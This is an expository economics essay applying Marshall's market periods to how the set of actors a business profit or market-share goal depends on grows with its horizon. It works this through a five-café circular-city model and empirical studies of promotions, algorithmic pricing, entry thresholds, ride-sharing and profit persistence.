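# Short-run and long-run market adjustment, and what a business goal depends on

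## Marshall's time periods and the footprint of a goal

In economics, the short run is a period in which firms can change how much they produce, but their plant, their workers' skills and the number of firms in the trade are fixed. In the long run, all of these can change, and so can firms' methods. Economists use the distinction mainly to explain prices. It also helps anyone setting a target for a business, or for an AI agent (an AI system that pursues an objective over many steps, such as setting prices or ordering stock), to work out whose behaviour decides whether the business meets the target. A shop with a profit target for the next three days depends on its customers and on the prices a few rivals have posted. Over three years, rivals can adopt new methods, newcomers can open next door, and landlords, suppliers, workers and lawmakers can change what they do.

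A goal's evaluation date is the day someone judges whether the business met it, and the goal's horizon is the time from now until that day.

### Marshall's method

The English economist Alfred Marshall gave the distinction its lasting form in *Principles of Economics* (1890). The causes that act on a price also act on one another, at different speeds, and nobody can study them all at once. Marshall therefore put some of them in what he called a "pound called Caeteris Paribus". A pound is an enclosure for stray animals, and the Latin means "other things being equal". The economist sets aside the causes that would complicate the question, works out the effect of the rest, and then brings the others back a few at a time. Marshall added that the causes in the pound continue to act in the world while the economist ignores them. This method gives exact answers to narrow questions, but those answers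 correspond less closely to real life.

Marshall illustrates the method with the fishing trade. Over a few days, the weather moves the price of fish. When a storm keeps boats in harbour, little fish reaches the market and buyers bid the price up. Sellers have only the fish already at market that day, and in Marshall's view what it cost to catch has no perceptible influence on the bargaining. The wider economy is also changing, but too slowly to matter within the week, so he treats it as constant.

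Records from New York a century later largely support Marshall's account. Graddy (2006), in *The Fulton Fish Market*, used one dealer's sales of whiting between December 1991 and May 1992. The average price rose from 33 cents a pound on one Friday in May to $1.75 on the next. She counted a day as stormy if, over the previous three days, the waves off Long Island had averaged more than 4.5 feet and the wind more than 18 knots. The overall average quantity was 6,335 pounds, with 2,371 pounds more on clear days than on stormy ones, and the price was about 32 cents lower on clear days. Supply also depended on prices. Fishermen went after other species when whiting had recently been cheap, and prices in Philadelphia and on the New Jersey docks affected how much whiting came to Fulton Street.

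Marshall next supposes that a cattle disease makes meat scarce for a year or two, and people turn to fish. He now holds the weather constant, because good and bad days cancel out over that time. He also holds constant the number of people brought up as seafarers, because it changes too slowly to make much difference before the meat supply recovers. He then considers the responses that are possible within a year or two. Good fishing wages persuade sailors to stay in their home ports instead of signing on to a ship, and owners send out old boats and vessels that weren't built for fishing. This extra labour and equipment is drawn in only by a higher price, so the level around which the daily price fluctuates rises.

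Finally, suppose people permanently lose their taste for meat. Over a generation the trade can train almost as many new fishermen as it needs, since the work calls for no rare natural gifts. Boatbuilders and net makers organise themselves better as they work on a larger scale, and a boat with its crew probably costs slightly less than before. The price then depends on how plentiful fish remain. Costs rise if boats have to go further and deeper for the same catch, but if fish stay as plentiful as ever, Marshall concludes that the price ends up lower than it began. An increase in demand that raises the price over two years can therefore lower it over thirty.

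Marshall left open whether fishing would deplete the sea. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) now classes 37.6% of fish stocks as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), and the FAO's Manuel Barange blames poor management more than illegal fishing. The state of the sea therefore depends partly on the officials who manage the catch. Marshall's account also leaves out fish farms, which now supply most of the fish that people eat, according to UN News' *Global fish production hits new high, but climate threats loom* (2026). A three-year plan could not fairly be faulted for missing this change, which took far longer, but any list of the people a goal depends on is limited by its author's guess about who might become involved.

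Allowing more causes to vary can also reverse an estimate more than once. Marshall imagines a cloth manufacturer estimating what he will have to pay his weavers. For the near future, he uses the local wage. If weavers are scarce locally and earn more than elsewhere in England, he should expect others to move in over several years and lower the wage. But he may also think that weavers are badly paid all over the country because too many people entered the trade half a generation ago. In that case, parents are already choosing other trades for their children, and he should expect those choices to eventually raise the wage he pays above the present average.

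### Four periods and no sharp line

Marshall sorts these cases into four classes by what "supply" can mean in each. The third column shows how each class applies to an invented town with five cafés.

| Period | What supply means | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Market period (a day or so) | Goods in stock or in sight | Pastries that came out of the oven this morning |
| Short run (a few months or a year) | What existing plant and skills can produce | Longer opening hours, extra shifts |
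| Long run (several years) | What new plant can produce, if it can pay for itself in the time | New cafés, bigger kitchens, newly trained staff |
| Secular change (a generation or more) | What the growth of knowledge, population and capital makes possible | A town that has grown, or lost the habit of drinking coffee out |

Marshall's short and long periods differ in the decision a producer faces. A locomotive builder with an order for a single engine asks whether his present works can fit it in. If the order is for a large number of engines, to be delivered over several years, he considers extending the works.

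The durations in the table are rough, and Marshall did not want anyone to rely on them. He wrote in his preface that time is continuous, and that the same period can be short for one question and long for another. Modern textbooks agree. In CORE Econ's *Short-run and long-run equilibria*, the two terms refer to what an analyst holds constant and have no fixed length, and OpenStax's *Entry and Exit Decisions in the Long Run* warns that neither a stopwatch nor a calendar can locate the line between them. *Long-Run Average Cost and Scale*, a chapter on managerial economics, gives the examples of a shop, which might remake itself within months, and a power station, which can take 20 years to plan, approve and build. Parts of a single firm also adjust at different speeds. LibreTexts' *The time frame* describes a software company that can add computing power at once but has to train its new developers.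 Marshall's own example was printing, where the supply of presses grows much faster than the supply of skilled compositors. So knowing that a period lasts three years is not enough to decide which causes to let vary; one also has to ask how long each group of causes takes to respond.

Marshall's method is good at showing which responses belong to which period, and where a price tends to settle once they have happened. It is much less help with how the price moves in the meantime, which matters for a goal with a date attached because the evaluation date may well fall before the price settles. Marshall also thought the method dangerous over very long periods, because indirect influences that look negligible can build up over a generation. Caldari (2017) sees a deeper problem in the attempt to fit the real passage of time into a static framework, and reports that Marshall himself found his solution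 unsatisfactory and incomplete.

### The footprint of a goal

Nearly every cause that leaves the pound in these examples is a choice made by a group of people: sailors stay at home, boatbuilders expand, and parents steer their children away from weaving. More such groups have time to act in a longer period. The **footprint** of a goal is the set of actors whose behaviour before the evaluation date makes a noticeable difference to whether the business meets the goal.

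"Noticeable" needs a threshold. Take two courses, *a* and *b*, that are realistically open to some group before the evaluation date, and let P(*a*) and P(*b*) be the probability that the business meets its goal in each case. The group belongs to the footprint if, for some such pair,

|P(*a*) − P(*b*)| ≥ δ

where δ is a cut-off that the analyst chooses, say five percentage points. A smaller δ gives a larger footprint. It also matters that the test applies to groups. One coffee drinker staying away hardly ever decides whether a café makes its target, whereas all of them together obviously can. Any comparison between a short horizon and a long one has to keep the same cut-off and the same grouping, or the result is an artefact.

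Each of the town's five cafés sells 200 cups a day at $4, so each has a market share (its sales as a fraction of all sales in the market) of 20%. A café takes in $800 a day and spends $200 on ingredients and $400 on staff, rent and other bills, which leaves an accounting profit of $200. Economic profit also subtracts what the owner's time and money could have earned elsewhere, so a business can make an accounting profit and still make an economic loss. OpenStax's *Explicit and Implicit Costs, and Accounting and Economic Profit* gives the example of a lawyer whose own practice would bring in $200,000 a year and have $85,000 of bills. Her accounting profit would be $115,000, but she would give up a $125,000 salary, leaving her $10,000 a year worse off. If a café owner could earn $120 a day working for someone else and $20 a day on the money tied up in the business, the café's economic profit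 is $60 a day.

One of them, Café A, aims to average at least $50 a day in economic profit. If a rival gives coffee away for a day and Café A sells 60 fewer cups, each bringing in $3 after ingredients, it loses $180. Averaged over three days, that is $60 a day, and Café A misses its target. Averaged over three years, it is 16 cents a day. If instead the landlord raises the rent by $18 a day when the lease is renewed in a year, that doesn't affect the three-day goal. Over three years, the increase applies for two years and averages $12 a day, which lowers Café A's profit to $48 a day, just below its target.

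A longer horizon removes causes as well as adding them, which is Marshall's point about the weather. If chance moves a café's daily profit up or down by a typical $90 (its standard deviation), independently from one day to the next, then the average over *n* days typically moves by $90/√*n*. This is about $52 over three days and under $3 over three years. Marshall put it more generally: over long periods, fitful causes largely cancel out and persistent ones dominate. A goal with a distant evaluation date therefore does not necessarily have a larger footprint. Its footprint is larger only if more groups with lasting effects come in than groups with passing effects drop out.

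### Dependence, knowledge and influence

A goal's footprint includes only those the outcome depends on. Whom the decision-maker must know about and whom it has reason to influence are separate questions, though people often confuse the three when they talk about what a business "has to deal with."

A business can depend on events it knows nothing about. Marshall describes market gardeners selling vegetables in a country town. Some of them can also sell in a second town, where dealers trade with London, so a change in London prices reaches the first town through people who may not know where it began. A business can also sometimes plan well without a full account of the people involved. Marshall's cloth manufacturer knows that anger and vanity cause strikes almost as often as money does, but he only needs to know whether strikes happen regularly enough to allow for. A café owner can likewise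 plan without knowing why coffee growers act as they do, as long as the wholesale price reflects what they are doing.

Sometimes, though, a decision-maker must know about people who will act only after the evaluation date. Corn dealers raise their prices today if they expect farmers to sow less next season. The dealers' guess can affect this week's result, even though the future sowing cannot affect it directly. Sellers also consider their own future sales. Marshall gives the example of a bale of cloth that costs £100 in materials, labour and other direct expenses, and £200 once its share of general expenses and normal profit is included. In a slack month, selling at any price above £100 is better than leaving the mill idle, but Marshall doubts that the price would often fall below £150, because producers fear spoiling the market for later. So even in the short run, predicting a rival's price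 this week may require knowing what the rival expects next year.

An agent has reason to influence an actor when changing that actor's behaviour would help meet the goal and the agent is able to change it. The second condition excludes many people. Under perfect competition, as OpenStax notes, no firm acting alone can affect the market price. Such a firm is a price taker, and its profit depends on the combined behaviour of its rivals, which it cannot change. Café A has only four rivals, so its prices can draw customers away from them and prompt them to respond. It can also bargain with its landlord, but it can do little about national employment law, which a chain with a thousand branches might be able to influence. Two businesses with similar footprints can therefore have reason to influence very different people, and this difference also matters when the decision-maker is an AI agent.

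### The claim to test

Marshall's account makes it plausible, but does not establish, that a profit or market-share goal evaluated years from now depends on far more actors than the same goal evaluated days from now. He was explaining the price of a commodity, not one seller's results, and he gives the order in which groups respond but seldom the size of the response. Profit and market-share goals may also behave differently. If the price of coffee beans rises equally for all five cafés, Café A's profit falls while its market share stays close to 20%.

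To test the claim on the town, and then use the result:

1. Fix the goal, the evaluation date and the cut-off for a noticeable difference.
2. Let customers and rivals' prices respond, over days and months.
3. Let rivals copy what works, let failing cafés close, and allow free entry, meaning that new firms can start up whenever they expect an economic profit.
4. Let suppliers, landlords, workers and lawmakers respond, and then the other markets to which they connect the town (economists call this general equilibrium analysis).
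5. Estimate how large each response is and how long it takes, and cross out those that are too small or come too late.
6. Among the actors that remain, pick out those whom an AI agent would have reason to influence, and compare that list with what AI agents have done when told to make a profit.
7. Write the objective, with its evaluation date, in the light of that list.

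## Tracing customers and rivals' prices over days and months

Predicting how customers and rival cafés will respond first requires a rule for who buys where. In *Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods*, Salop (1979) analysed a market whose sellers are evenly spaced around a circle. Customers live all along it, so each seller competes directly only with its two neighbours. Lecture notes from MIT (2014) give petrol stations on the ring road around Indianapolis as an example, and call some of the assumptions odd, such as that everyone has to travel along the circle and that all the sellers offer the same product.

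### Five cafés on a ring

The five cafés are evenly spaced around a ring in the order A, B, C, D, E, so Café A's neighbours are B and E. A thousand customers live evenly spread around the ring. Each buys one cup a day from the café where the price plus the cost of walking there is lowest for her. Walking the whole ring would cost her *t* = $10 in time and effort, so walking from one café to the next costs $2.

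This section needs simpler costs than the previous one. A cup now costs *c* = $2 to make, including labour. Each café also has fixed costs of $400 a day, which include what the owner's time and money could earn elsewhere.

Consider a customer who lives between A and B, at a distance *x* from A, measured as a fraction of the ring. Café B is then 1/5 − *x* away. She is indifferent between the two when

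A's price + 10*x* = B's price + 10(1/5 − *x*)

which gives *x* = (B's price − A's price)/20 + 1/10. Everyone who lives between her and Café A buys from A. The same calculation applies on E's side, and adding the two distances and multiplying by 1,000 gives A's daily sales:

sales = 1,000 × [(average of B's and E's prices − A's price)/10 + 1/5]

A café sells 200 cups when it charges the same as its neighbours, and 10 more cups for every 10 cents its price is below their average. This formula stops working when neighbouring cafés' prices differ by $2 or more, because then even people who live next door to the more expensive café would walk to the cheaper one.

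Café A's daily profit is (price − *c*) × sales − $400. A slightly higher price earns more on each cup but loses some customers, and the two effects balance at

best price = 1 + (neighbours' average price + *c*)/2

If all five cafés have the same costs and charge the same price, only $4 satisfies this equation. Each café then sells 200 cups at a margin of $2 each, and the resulting $400 just covers its fixed costs, so its economic profit is zero. The $2 margin equals the cost of the walk between neighbouring cafés. Barro uses the model to explain mark-ups, and attributes them to the threat that a store will lose its customers at the borders with neighbouring stores.

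### A profit goal

Suppose Café A finds a way to make a cup for $1 and aims for an average economic profit of at least $150 a day. If it keeps its price at $4, it earns $200 a day. If the other cafés stay at $4, its best price is $3.50, at which it sells 250 cups and earns $225 a day.

A earns the extra $25 only if it sells 50 additional cups to people who live roughly halfway between it and a neighbour, and they must first notice the new price and change their habits. If fewer than 40 of them do so, A would have earned more by leaving its price alone. That is a real possibility over three days, but the formula leaves it out because it assumes that everyone knows every price.

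The only rivals' prices in A's sales formula are B's and E's. If C and D charged $3 during a promotion while B and E stayed at $4, A would still sell 250 cups.

Suppose all five cafés now review their prices once a month, and each chooses the price that would be best against last month's prices. At the first review, B and E have each lost 25 customers to A, and they cut their price to about $3.88, which lowers A's profit to $194. C and D do not change their prices yet, because their own neighbours were still charging $4. At the second review, they respond to the cuts by B and E and lower their price to $3.97. B and E respond to C and D at the third review, which is the first time a decision by the two far cafés affects A's sales. After a few more rounds, A charges $3.42, B and E charge $3.84, and C and D charge $3.95.

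| Situation | A's price | A's sales | A's daily profit | Rivals whose prices matter to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's costs fall | $4.00 | 200 | $0 | B and E |
| Costs fall, rivals stay at $4 | $3.50 | 250 | $225 | B and E |
| B and E have repriced once | $3.50 | 238 | $194 | B and E |
| All five have settled | $3.42 | 242 | $186 | B, C, D and E |

Small price cuts by C and D hardly change A's profit, and their $3 promotion has no effect on A if its neighbours keep their prices fixed. But when every café is free to respond to the promotion, B and E cut their prices to $3.57 and A cuts its to $3.29. A then earns $122 a day and misses its $150 target, so the goal's footprint now includes C and D.

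Rivals' responses also change A's best price. Cutting to $3.50 sets off a series of cuts that leaves A earning $186. At $4 it would have kept earning $200, because no rival would have had a reason to change its price. If A could choose a price and hold it while the others adjusted, its best price would be about $3.88, which earns $201. A manager judged on results after three days should therefore cut the price much more than one judged on results after a year.

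### A market-share goal

In the next case, Café A's cost is again $2 a cup, but its goal is now a market share of at least 25%. It cuts its price to $3. While the other cafés keep charging $4, it sells 300 cups and has 30% of the market. It also loses $100 a day, but this doesn't affect whether it meets its goal.

The outcome depends on how the rivals choose their prices. If each chooses its most profitable price in response, B and E settle at about $3.73, and A keeps 27% of the market at a loss of $127 a day. If they match A's price instead, A's share returns to 20% as soon as B and E charge $3. Cafés C and D then lose customers to B and E, and once C and D also match the price, every café sells 200 cups and loses $200 a day. So A reaches its target if its rivals maximise profit but not if they match its price, even though their costs and customers are the same in both cases.

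A neighbour has little immediate reason to match A's price. With A at $3 and C still at $4, Café B loses $100 a day if it does nothing and $150 if it matches A. Its best reply is to charge $3.75, which still loses $94. An owner who matches must care about something besides this week's profit, such as market share or what A will learn for next time.

### Whether rivals respond at all

A's neighbours also lose little by doing nothing when lower costs lead A to cut its price to $3.50. Café B would gain only $1.56 a day by repricing to $3.88, which may not pay for a new menu. Yet when both neighbours reprice, A loses $31 a day. A's profit therefore depends on decisions that barely affect its neighbours' own profits, so A cannot safely use those profits to predict what they will do.

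Research on supermarket brands suggests that they usually do not react when a rival promotes or advertises. *Competitive Reactions and the Cross-Sales Effects of Advertising and Promotion* (Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues, 2002) used four years of weekly Dutch sales records covering 442 product categories, and followed up to three leading brands in each. For each pair of brands, the researchers made two forecasts, one with and one without an unexpected promotion or burst of advertising by the first brand. The difference between the forecasts measures how the second brand reacts. In the short run, 53.7% of rivals did not change their own promotions after a price promotion, while 30.4% promoted more heavily and 15.9% promoted less. After a burst of advertising, 82.5% did not change their advertising.

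Rivals often had no loss to respond to, because about 60% of the promotions had no measurable effect on their sales and another 20% raised them. Rivals responded more strongly when they had lost more sales and when the attacker was a powerful brand, and less strongly when they were much weaker than the attacker. Of the brands that lost sales to a promotion and responded with their own, only 34% gained sales by doing so. The same researchers' published article, *Competitive reactions to advertising and promotion attacks* (2005), concludes that not responding is often sound, and that the results of most campaigns depend mainly on consumers.

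These findings apply only partly to the town. A supermarket promotion can persuade people to buy more of a product, so a rival need not lose what the promoter gains. Customers on the ring buy a fixed thousand cups a day, so every cup A gains comes from a neighbour. That should make retaliation more likely than it was in the Dutch data. But five sellers make a concentrated market, and Steenkamp and colleagues found milder price reactions where a few brands dominated. More importantly, they studied temporary promotions, whereas a café whose costs have fallen permanently can keep its price down. A rival that would ignore a two-week offer may not ignore a permanent cut.

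Customers tend to return to their old habits as well. Pauwels, Hanssens and Siddarth (2002), in *The Long-Term Effects of Price Promotions*, studied weekly purchases of one perishable and one storable product. They found that promotions had virtually no permanent effect on how often people bought the product, which brand they chose or how much they bought. The effects of advertising vary more. Dekimpe and Hanssens (1995), in *The Persistence of Marketing Effects on Sales*, studied a chain of home-improvement shops and found that some of its advertising, though not all, shifted the trend of sales. Print advertisements about prices gave a strong boost that mostly faded. So if a café's goal is its market share in six months, a promotion this week probably won't help, but an advertising campaign might.

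Rivals that seldom respond can still belong in the footprint, which depends on what they could realistically do before the evaluation date. If B and E both cut their price to $3 while A charged $3.50, A's profit of $225 would become a loss of $25. A record of seldom responding makes such a cut less likely, but B and E stay in the footprint unless something stops them from repricing in time. The far cafés, C and D, affect A only through the prices of B and E, so A can ignore them if B and E never reprice.

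It is reasonable to assume that rivals won't react when A's price cut is brief and takes few customers from any one of them, and when they check and change their prices by hand. The last condition is becoming less common as software takes over this work.

### From monthly reviews to minutes

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, recall that petrol station managers often used to look at their competitors' signs once a day, on the way to work, and then change their own prices by hand. They contrast this with a seller of online repricing software that advertises a reaction time of 90 seconds. They also cite the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which says Amazon estimated that it could detect price changes for thousands of its most popular products almost anywhere on the internet within hours.

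Small firms can buy similar tools. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, catalogued 185 of them from 130 suppliers. Suppliers typically say their tools can change prices within a few minutes, and some tools cost only a few dozen euros a month. Many follow fixed rules, such as keeping a shop's price €5 above its cheapest competitor's as long as this leaves a minimum margin. Others learn by trial and error how customers and competitors react. Calzolari and Hanspach relied on the suppliers' own descriptions, so the tools may be slower than advertised.

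A fixed rule of this kind applies whether the gain is $1.56 or $156, because changing a price on a screen costs almost nothing. If all five cafés used such software, the responses that took three monthly reviews to reach A could reach it in a morning. A would then earn $186 a day almost from the start, compared with an average of about $204 over the first three months under monthly reviews. A weekend promotion by C and D could push A's daily earnings below $150 before the weekend was over. A's three-day goal would depend on all four rivals, as its goal for several months did when everyone repriced by hand.

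Actual markets have both fast and slow sellers. Brown and MacKay had already found, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, that large online retailers update prices at regular intervals, which differ between firms, and that faster firms respond quickly to slower rivals' price changes. Their 2025 paper considers a firm that commits to software that responds to a rival's price within moments. The slower firm then gains little by undercutting it, so both can end up charging more than if they had set prices at the same time, even if the slower firm considers only its current profit.

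Rivals can also follow a price upwards. Eunsun Kim, a doctoral candidate at UCLA, recorded the prices of 216 products at large online retailers about every two hours from November 2024 to June 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals*. Amazon raised a price in roughly 10% of cases when no rival had just done so, and in more than 30% shortly after one had. These increases were concentrated in the first hours after the rival's increase. Both sellers may sometimes have been reacting to the same rise in a supplier's price, though Kim still found a clear difference after allowing for the product, the retailer and the week. A café that expects to lose customers to a cheaper rival when it raises its price could therefore find that the rival matches the new price the same day.

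Prices can take a long time to settle even when sellers react quickly. German petrol stations provide good evidence because they have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time since 2013. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied stations across the country from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in three measures: how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. A station met their test if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 30% of stations did, most of them in mid-2017. Well-run stations might be more likely to buy the software and might also earn more anyway. To separate the software's effect from that of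 good management, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted.

In local markets with two stations, margins rose by about 38% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted it. Around the same time, stations in these markets became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did, while their response to price increases did not change. Assad and colleagues infer that the software gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

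*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, puts adoption at about 20% of stations and the average rise in margins at 15%, up from 9% in the earlier version of the study. The final article by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still finds that in markets with two or three stations, margins rise only if all of them adopt. The one-year delay is less certain than that result, because most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, only about 18 months later. If the delay is real, an owner who judged profit three months after both stations in a market adopted would have seen no rise in margin, while one who waited 18 months would have seen it.

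A change in the law can also alter how often rivals reprice. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat (2025), cited a cartel office figure of about 18 price changes a day at each petrol station. *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise* (2026), a paper from the Bundestag's research service, gives an average of 22 and notes that the law set no limit. Later in 2026, Germany limited stations to one price increase a day, at noon, though they can still cut prices at any time. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the government's first review counted only six or seven changes a day. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, an early study from the research institute ZEW, concludes that the rule made prices more transparent but, if anything, raised them. By September the Bundesrat was discussing whether to abolish the rule, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).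 A station owner who set a year-end profit target at the start of 2026 could not have assumed that even the pace of rivals' price changes would stay the same.

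## Tracing entry, exit and imitation over years

Over three years, Café A's rivals can not only change their prices but also learn A's cheaper method or close, and newcomers can open. On the ring of five cafés, the new method cut A's cost from $2 a cup to $1. A earned $225 a day while its rivals still charged $4, and $186 once they had all adjusted their prices, but it is unlikely to keep earning either amount.

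### Imitation and exit

The other four cafés used to break even. If none of them copies the method, A's neighbours, B and E, now lose about $61 a day each, and C and D lose about $21 each, so all four have a strong reason to find out how A does it. If only Café B copies the method, its $61 loss becomes a profit of $112. A's profit falls to $112, because the two cafés are now in the same position.

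If all four rivals copy A, the price falls to $3. Every café again sells 200 cups at a margin of $2, which just covers its fixed costs, and A's profit returns to zero. Customers get the whole saving of $1 a cup. The rivals are no richer than they were before A's discovery, but none of them can afford not to copy it, because the last café still using the old method would lose $151 a day.

| What the rivals do | A's daily profit | A's market share |
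|---|---|---|
| Keep charging $4 (the three-day case) | $225 | 25% |
| Adjust prices, but nobody copies or closes | $186 | 24% |
| One far café copies | $161 | 24% |
| One neighbour copies | $112 | 23% |
| Both neighbours copy | $43 | 21% |
| All four copy | $0 | 20% |
| One neighbour closes, nobody copies | $451 | 29% |

If A's target is $150 a day, it can survive imitation by C or D alone but not by B or E alone.

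The last row assumes that the four remaining cafés space themselves out evenly, which takes time because a café can't move until its lease ends. If Café B closed and the others stayed put, Café A would have a double-width gap on one side and would earn about $603 a day. Café B might also stay open for a while despite its losses, because its fixed costs include what its owner could earn elsewhere. If that is $140 a day, as in the earlier example, the café still makes an accounting profit of $79 a day.

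A profit of $451 would tempt someone to open in the gap B left. A newcomer using the old method would lose money there, as B did, but one who knew A's method could earn $112. So A's gain from B's closure is safe only while nobody else learns the method.

The three-day answer is therefore $225, and the three-year answer ranges from $0 to $451, depending on what other people do. These are daily profits once prices and locations have settled. An average over the three years also depends on when the changes happen. If A earns $186 a day for one year and all four rivals then copy it, A averages $62 a day. To average $150, it would have to keep the method to itself for about 29 months.

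### Free entry

The ring also shows how many cafés the town can support. The lecture notes *Circular city model* set out the decision in two stages: firms first choose whether to pay the fixed cost of entering, and those that enter then compete on price. If *N* evenly spaced cafés all have the same costs, each charges *t*/*N* more than a cup costs to make, where *t* is the $10 cost of walking round the whole ring. Each café serves an equal share of the customers, so

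daily profit = *t* × customers / *N*² − fixed cost

Under free entry, new cafés open as long as they expect this to be positive. Setting it to zero gives

*N* = √(*t* × customers / fixed cost)

With 1,000 customers and fixed costs of $400, *N* is √25, or five. Suppose the town then grows to 1,440 customers. Each of the five cafés now sells 288 cups at the old $2 margin and earns $176 a day. The formula now gives √36, or six, so a sixth café can open. The cafés are then closer together, so the margin falls to $1.67. Each café sells 240 cups, and profit returns to zero.

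The number of customers has risen by 44% and the number of cafés by only 20%. Newcomers make the market more competitive, so each café needs more customers to cover the same fixed costs. Free entry also doesn't always bring profit down to exactly zero, because nobody can open a fraction of a café. With 1,200 customers, five cafés would each earn $80 a day, but six would each lose $67, so the five could go on earning $80 indefinitely even with no barrier to entry.

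The sixth café returns A's profit to where it was before the town grew, but A's market share falls from 20% to 16.7%. That drop matters to an owner with a share target, while an owner who only wanted to break even could ignore both the town's growth and the new café.

The formula assumes that newcomers take all their customers from existing cafés. American radio comes close to this. Berry and Waldfogel studied 135 local radio markets and found that a new station mostly drew listeners from other stations and added few to the total, according to a summary in *Entry*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Ellison.

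### How large a town each further firm needs

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, estimated the population a town needs to support one firm, two firms and so on. They used phone books and trade directories to count the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated American towns, typically county seats in the West. Every town was at least 20 miles from the nearest place with 1,000 people, which made it easier to identify all the competitors. They reasoned that if a town has three dentists, three can make a living there but a fourth could not. Comparing towns, after allowing for differences such as income and recent population growth, shows roughly where each population threshold lies.

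A town needs about 500 people to support its first druggist or tyre dealer, and 700 to 900 to support its first doctor or dentist. Each later firm requires more people than the first. In one version of the estimates, two tyre dealers need 85% more people per dealer than one does, and three need 28% more per dealer than two. The fourth and fifth dealers raise the number per dealer by only 4% and 2%. These figures imply towns of roughly 1,850 people for two dealers, 3,550 for three, 4,900 for four and 6,300 for five.

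In *Entry and competition in highly concentrated banking markets*, Cetorelli (2002) applied the method to banks in 2,257 rural American counties. A county needs about 2,170 people to support two banks, 5,780 for three, 11,210 for four, 17,090 for five and 23,830 for six. The increases in people per bank are closer to those on the ring than the increases in people per tyre dealer are.

| Change in number of firms | Café ring | Tyre dealers | Rural banks |
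|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 | 50% | 28% | 78% |
| From 3 to 4 | 33% | 4% | 45% |
| From 4 to 5 | 25% | 2% | 22% |
| From 5 to 6 | 20% | not estimated | 16% |

When each firm needs more customers than before, competition has probably lowered the profit on each customer. On that reading, competition among tyre dealers hardly increases after the third dealer enters. But in *Market Size and Competition*, Grant, Kesternich and colleagues show that in a standard model, the increase in customers needed per firm first grows and then shrinks as firms enter, even though competition does not follow the same pattern. They advise using these figures as evidence about competition only from the third entrant onwards.

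Bresnahan and Reiss also checked prices separately, by having an interviewer phone tyre dealers for quotes. After adjusting for quality and local wages, they found that prices were about 8% lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one, and did not differ reliably between towns with three, four and five. Prices in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had many more dealers, were about 20% lower still. So five sellers are not enough to bring prices down to big-city levels, even if the fifth makes little difference by itself.

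The lesson for Café A is that a town has to grow a good deal before it can support another competitor. Both studies compare different places at one time, so they don't show how long the competitor then takes to arrive. Their estimates of how many firms a shrinking town can attract may also be wrong. As Ellison points out, many of the towns were in decline, and a firm that has already paid its start-up costs may stay where no newcomer would open.

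### How soon entry affects profits

A newcomer can affect existing firms before it sells anything. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) studied American airlines facing the low-fare carrier Southwest. As Southwest expanded its network, it suddenly became more likely to start flying certain routes, for instance because it now served the airports at both ends. The existing airlines cut their fares significantly on those routes. More than half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before its first flight on a route.

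Some of those cuts may have been attempts to keep Southwest out, but they reduced fares whatever the motive. If Café A's rivals likewise cut prices when they saw a sign for a new café in an empty shop window, A could miss its profit target because of a café that opened after the evaluation date or never opened. However, airlines have unusually good information about one another's plans, while a small café's opening may well surprise everyone.

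Where sellers can enter easily, the whole adjustment can take only weeks. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) uses 138 weeks of data from 36 American cities, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber set the basic fare in each city and changed it several times, while drivers chose their own hours. The researchers compared cities whose fares changed at different times and by different amounts, allowing for each city's trend.

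After a 10% fare increase, drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6% in the first week. By the eighth week the gain had shrunk to about 1%. Drivers were working longer hours and passengers were taking fewer trips, so drivers spent less of their working time carrying passengers. Averaged over the whole period, the effect on hourly earnings was 0.7%, too small to distinguish from zero.

New drivers account for only part of the adjustment. The number of active drivers rose, but the hours worked by each driver rose more, and the estimate for new sign-ups was too imprecise to be useful. In *Labor market equilibration*, an earlier version of the study, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle attribute the speed of the adjustment both to existing drivers being able to work as many hours as they liked and to new ones facing few obstacles. Two of the three researchers worked for Uber and owned shares in it. Their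 earnings figures also leave out fuel and other running costs, though an estimate that subtracts these costs gives a similar but less precise result.

A driver with an earnings goal for next week would therefore depend mainly on Uber's new fare, while one with a goal for the next six months would depend much more on how other drivers responded to it. The same can happen over much longer periods. Hall and colleagues cite Hsieh and Moretti's work on American estate agents, who earn a fixed percentage of each house's sale price. Higher house prices did not raise agents' earnings over ten years, because more agents competed for the sales.

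### How long unusual profits last

Drivers and estate agents need little equipment and can start work quickly, but large companies are very different. Economists often model a large company's profit this year as a constant, plus a fraction of last year's profit, plus a random amount. The larger the fraction, the more slowly an unusual profit fades. If it is 0.5, one eighth of the excess remains after three years, and if it is 0.8, about half does. The constant allows for a company whose profit settles permanently above or below the competitive norm.

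*On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run* applied this equation to 156 American companies from 1950 to 1999. In 46% of them, profits did not converge on the norm. With a more flexible method that allows for changing trends, the figure was nearly 70%. Both figures include companies whose profits stayed below the norm as well as above it.

The choice of method can matter even more than those two percentages suggest. *The competitive environment hypothesis revisited* used data on more than 150 American companies over 50 years and let profits follow different patterns in different periods. It concluded that the simple equation often finds high persistence because it fits the data poorly. *Tracing the dynamics of competition*, which covers more than a hundred American firms, found that the rate at which profits fade changes over time.

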